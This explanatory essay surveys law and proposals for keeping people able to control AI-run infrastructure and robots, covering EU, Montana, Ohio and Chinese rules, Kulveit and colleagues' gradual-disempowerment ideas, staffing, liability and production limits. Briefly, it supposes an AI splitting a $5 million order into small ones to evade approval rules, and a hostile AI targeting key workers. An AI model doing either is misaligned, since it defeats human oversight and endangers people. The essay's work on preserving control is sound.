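The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers insisted on fixed dates.

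Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. Under the new regulation, AI does not perform a safety function if its only purpose is to improve performance, automate work or make it more convenient. A European version of Melbourne's pump optimiser would therefore probably be exempt. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines, in which AI pressure sensors in water networks and software that adjusts traffic lights are high-risk, but software that forecasts electricity demand or predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not.

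A system can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, which might cover an AI that could overdose a town's water with chlorine. But the AI Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. The Commission compares one of its examples, a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, to an emergency button. On a strict reading, the act covers an AI alarm but not an AI that a water plant can't run without, even though people are more likely to become dependent on the latter.

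The draft guidelines also limit the infrastructure rules to operators that a government has formally designated as critical, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same software could therefore be high-risk in a city's waterworks but exempt in a small town's if only the city's operator has been designated.

Older systems are exempt too, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if a supplier sells the first unit of a controller in November 2027, a private water company could buy another in 2035 and neither company would have to meet the new duties. But older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI that changes often is the most likely to lose the exemption, since a major update could end it.

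### Machines that change after sale

A learned controller that keeps training can become unsafe after passing every test. The EU's Machinery Regulation is partly a response to this problem. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026).

Manufacturers will have to assess how such a machine will behave after they sell it, including where it will move and what tasks it will do, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*. The machine must stay within the tasks and space the manufacturer defines, and it must record data about its safety decisions. People must always be able to correct it. An outside body must check that any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" meets the rules, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

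The duties can also apply to a factory that owns the machine. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update*, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine counts as its manufacturer and must have it assessed again. A factory that retrains the software that keeps its robots from hitting people might therefore need a new assessment.

The outside check is compulsory only for learned components that perform a safety function. A robot that learned how to grasp parts but relies on an ordinary laser scanner to avoid people could be exempt. Suppliers may also argue that a model isn't "self-evolving" if they trained it once and then froze it, even though replacing it with a new version could change the robot's behaviour as much as continued learning would.

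The 2026 regulation also removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Montana's missing shutdown rule

In early 2025, Montana came close to requiring a manual fallback. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

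Lawmakers removed both requirements before passing the bill. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that an operator have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The operator can write the policy after the AI is in control. The act sets no penalty for failing to write one and doesn't require operators to show it to anyone.

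Montana's act applies to 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). But it covers only AI that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define, and it exempts AI that performs a "narrow procedural task". An operator could argue that choosing pumps is such a task.

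The act may also make stronger rules harder to introduce. A government in Montana that restricts the lawful use of computers in a way that infringes property rights or free expression must show that the restriction is necessary and serves a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final act lists writing a risk policy instead. A city that required a shutdown switch at a private power station might therefore have to defend its rule in court.

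Some of the act's supporters seem to have missed the change. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) urges Michigan to pass a similar law and wrongly says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism.

In Ohio, a House committee has approved the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would also require a risk policy but not a shutdown switch. A New Hampshire bill failed to become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI models. Those laws mainly concern the companies that develop the models rather than the plants that use them.

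States that want to go further may face opposition from the federal government. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

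### Chinese rules

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a factory that uses a language model only to write its own control code. Under separate regulations from 2021, operators of critical information infrastructure, which can include energy, transport and water systems, must have a security team and assess their risks at least once a year. These cybersecurity regulations don't require operators to be able to run a plant without AI.

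The government encourages automation in mining, largely for safety. In 2024, the mine safety regulator and six other agencies set targets for 2026. They wanted robots and other smart equipment to do at least 30 per cent of the dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines, and at least 10 per cent fewer people to work underground.

China has gone further than the EU or Montana on staffing for robotaxis. Its transport ministry's December 2023 trial guidelines call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The guidelines don't apply to factory robots or power grids.

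### Measuring human influence

Researchers have proposed much more than any of these governments has enacted. To prevent a gradual loss of control, a measure has to take effect before people depend on the AI, and it has to survive competition between states. Outsiders also need some way to verify that companies and governments are complying.

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people still have. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as what proportion of major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. In politics, they would track how complicated laws have become and how much police forces and armies rely on AI. They would also look for feedback loops, such as companies using AI to lobby for weaker rules on AI. Nobody yet knows what level of any indicator should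 cause alarm, which they list as a research question.

A regulator could measure practical control of physical systems more directly by asking operators to switch off the AI and run the plant without it. It would have to weight the results by the number of people each plant serves. Suppose 40 of a country's 50 waterworks pass such a drill, but the 10 that fail supply 60 per cent of the population. The pass rate by number of plants is 80 per cent, even though most people's water depends on AI.

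Some indicators would be easy to manipulate. A company could report that people approve every change its AI makes, even if one tired operator clicks "yes" to everything. A drill is harder to fake, especially if an inspector chooses the date.

Cotra proposes mapping the people the AI supply chain needs. If the map showed that the number needed to keep chip plants running had fallen from thousands to dozens, governments would know that workers there were losing their power to stop production. But chip makers closely guard details of their plants, and a hostile government or AI system could use a public map to choose which people to target.

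Measurement costs little enough to continue under competitive pressure, and it can begin before people depend on AI. However, it changes nothing unless someone acts on the results. A law could specify in advance which results require action. For example, it could ban further automation of waterworks in any region where fewer than 90 per cent of people get their water from plants that passed the last drill.

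### Limits on AI and required staff

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting how independently AI can act in some fields, and restricting its right to own assets or trade. Governments could tax income from AI progressively and use some of the money to subsidise human work in important industries.

Companies could follow many of these rules without giving people any real influence. If a law required a director to approve every purchase above $1 million, an AI could split a $5 million order into 100 orders of $50,000. A ban on AI owning companies would have made little difference to Luna's shop, because Andon Labs owns it and Luna makes the everyday decisions.

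Staffing rules are easier to check, because inspectors can look at rotas and payrolls. They can also apply before a company has dismissed its experienced workers. But they can be expensive. If Waymo had to follow the Chinese ratio, its 3,000 cars would need 1,000 remote assistants on duty instead of about 70. Covering each post around the clock takes five people, so Waymo would need 5,000 staff instead of 350. That is still only a third of the about 15,000 drivers needed to keep 3,000 ordinary taxis on the road day and night.

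A staffing rule would help people keep control only if it also gave the staff regular practice. Such rules are most likely to survive competition in local services such as taxis and water, or where one agreement covers all the competitors, as the American dockworkers' contract does.

### Liability

A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI causes has a reason to keep the AI under control. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California have not been able to escape liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). For products sold after 9 December 2026, a new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI and any faulty updates they control. People can claim compensation under the directive for injuries and damage to private property, but a factory owner can't claim for damage to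 the factory's machines.

Liability works poorly when a failure could cause more damage than the company responsible can pay for. Suppose a supplier worth $1 billion runs a region's power grid, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the supplier can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that prevented the failure for $20 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but the supplier would lose money by paying for it.

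Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have its own money at stake and might inspect the grid. But insurers would struggle to price a kind of failure that has never happened. Liability also does little about dependence, because there is nobody to compensate while a plant runs well, even if its last skilled operator retired years ago.

### Limits on robot production and pace

Governments could require a licence to make general-purpose robots in large numbers. Before doubling production, a manufacturer might have to show that people can stop and repair its existing robots. The requirement would take effect before a country depended on the robots. Inspectors could count robots at the factory or track scarce parts such as precision reducers, but they would also have to watch car plants, which manufacturers could convert to make robots.

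No single country could limit robot production for long if its rivals kept expanding theirs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol offers a partial model. It limited production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. However, manufacturers could replace most of those chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas a country that gave up robots might lose much of its future income and military strength.

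An international agreement on how fast robot industries may grow would have the same difficulty, and its success would depend heavily on how quickly inspectors could detect cheating. In a hypothetical case, two equally strong countries agree to let their robot industries double only every two years, but one secretly lets its industry double every year.

| Time before anyone notices | Cheating country | Honest country | Cheater's advantage |
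|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times its starting size | 1.2 times | 19 per cent |
| 3 years | 8 times | 2.8 times | 183 per cent |

If one country cheated on an agreement, the other could probably catch up after six months, but after three years it might be too late. Satellites can help with verification by detecting new factories and power stations, but they can't show whether an existing factory has started running at night or whether better software has doubled what each robot can do. Checking this would require inspectors to enter factories, and both governments would worry about industrial spying.

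### Ownership and political influence

If machines did most of the work, people who owned shares in them could still have an income. A government could set up a public fund that bought part of the robot industry and paid every citizen a dividend. The shares would be cheaper if the fund bought them before the industry grew. The fund could also invest abroad, so it wouldn't lose everything if production moved to another country. Auditors could check what it owned.

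Wider ownership therefore does well on timing, competition and verification, but it protects income more than control. Citizens who own the pumps through a fund still can't run them, and they may not be able to protect the income either. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in 2017. Alaskans could vote the governor out, but citizens would have less power over a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

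Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening people's influence directly through faster and more representative democratic processes, and through rules that make AI systems or their output understandable to people. They also propose better forecasting, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow. A delegate could help a town bargain with the supplier of its pump optimiser. But if the townspeople couldn't understand the negotiations, they would have trouble telling whether the delegate was serving them, and would then depend on the delegate instead of the supplier.

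Kulveit and colleagues accept that giving people more direct power might not be enough, because AI could also shape what people want. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. They say nobody yet has a convincing picture of what such a society would look like. The idea therefore can't be tested as a policy, but research could start now, and no country would lose much by funding it.

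| Proposal | Does it act before people depend on AI? | Can it survive competition between states? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Yes, if it starts soon | Yes, because it costs little | Inspectors who watch drills |
| Limits on AI decisions and assets | Yes, but companies can evade them | Mainly in local services | Auditors, with difficulty |
| Required staff | Yes, if the staff get practice | Mainly in local services | Labour inspectors |
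| Liability | Only if companies expect to pay | Partly, since it can cover foreign suppliers | Courts, after the harm |
| Production licences | Yes | Only if most producers join | Factory inspectors |
| Agreement on pace | Yes | Only if the main powers join | Foreign inspectors and satellites |
| Wider ownership | Yes, and it costs less early on | Mostly | Auditors |
| AI delegates | Unclear, because people may come to depend on them | Probably, if they help people compete | Nobody has a reliable method yet |

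### The case against limits

Rules that delay automation can lead to avoidable deaths. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a rule that postponed their widespread use by one year would lead to nearly 20,000 more deaths. The same argument applies to robots that replace miners underground.

Limits can also make people poorer. If full automation raised living standards as much as Binder expects, the poorest people would lose the most from a delay. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for states, warns that broad licensing could keep new companies out and slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Licences that only a few large companies could afford might also concentrate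 control of the machines, making it easier for a small group to seize power.

These arguments are strong against banning useful machines but much weaker against keeping people able to run essential services. A yearly drill at a waterworks doesn't delay driverless cars, and in the hypothetical utility with 20 pumping stations, the manual fallback saved more than it cost. A city can also safely let robotaxis spread faster than AI that runs its only water supply, because passengers have other ways to get around.

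The security objection is harder to answer. Manual fallbacks make a country safer, because depending on AI it can't switch off leaves it vulnerable to sabotage and faulty updates. But limits on robot production would leave a country weaker, however well it controlled its own machines, if a rival kept building robots and turned some of its factories over to weapons. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept such limits without an agreement to inspect each other's factories, which could take years to negotiate.
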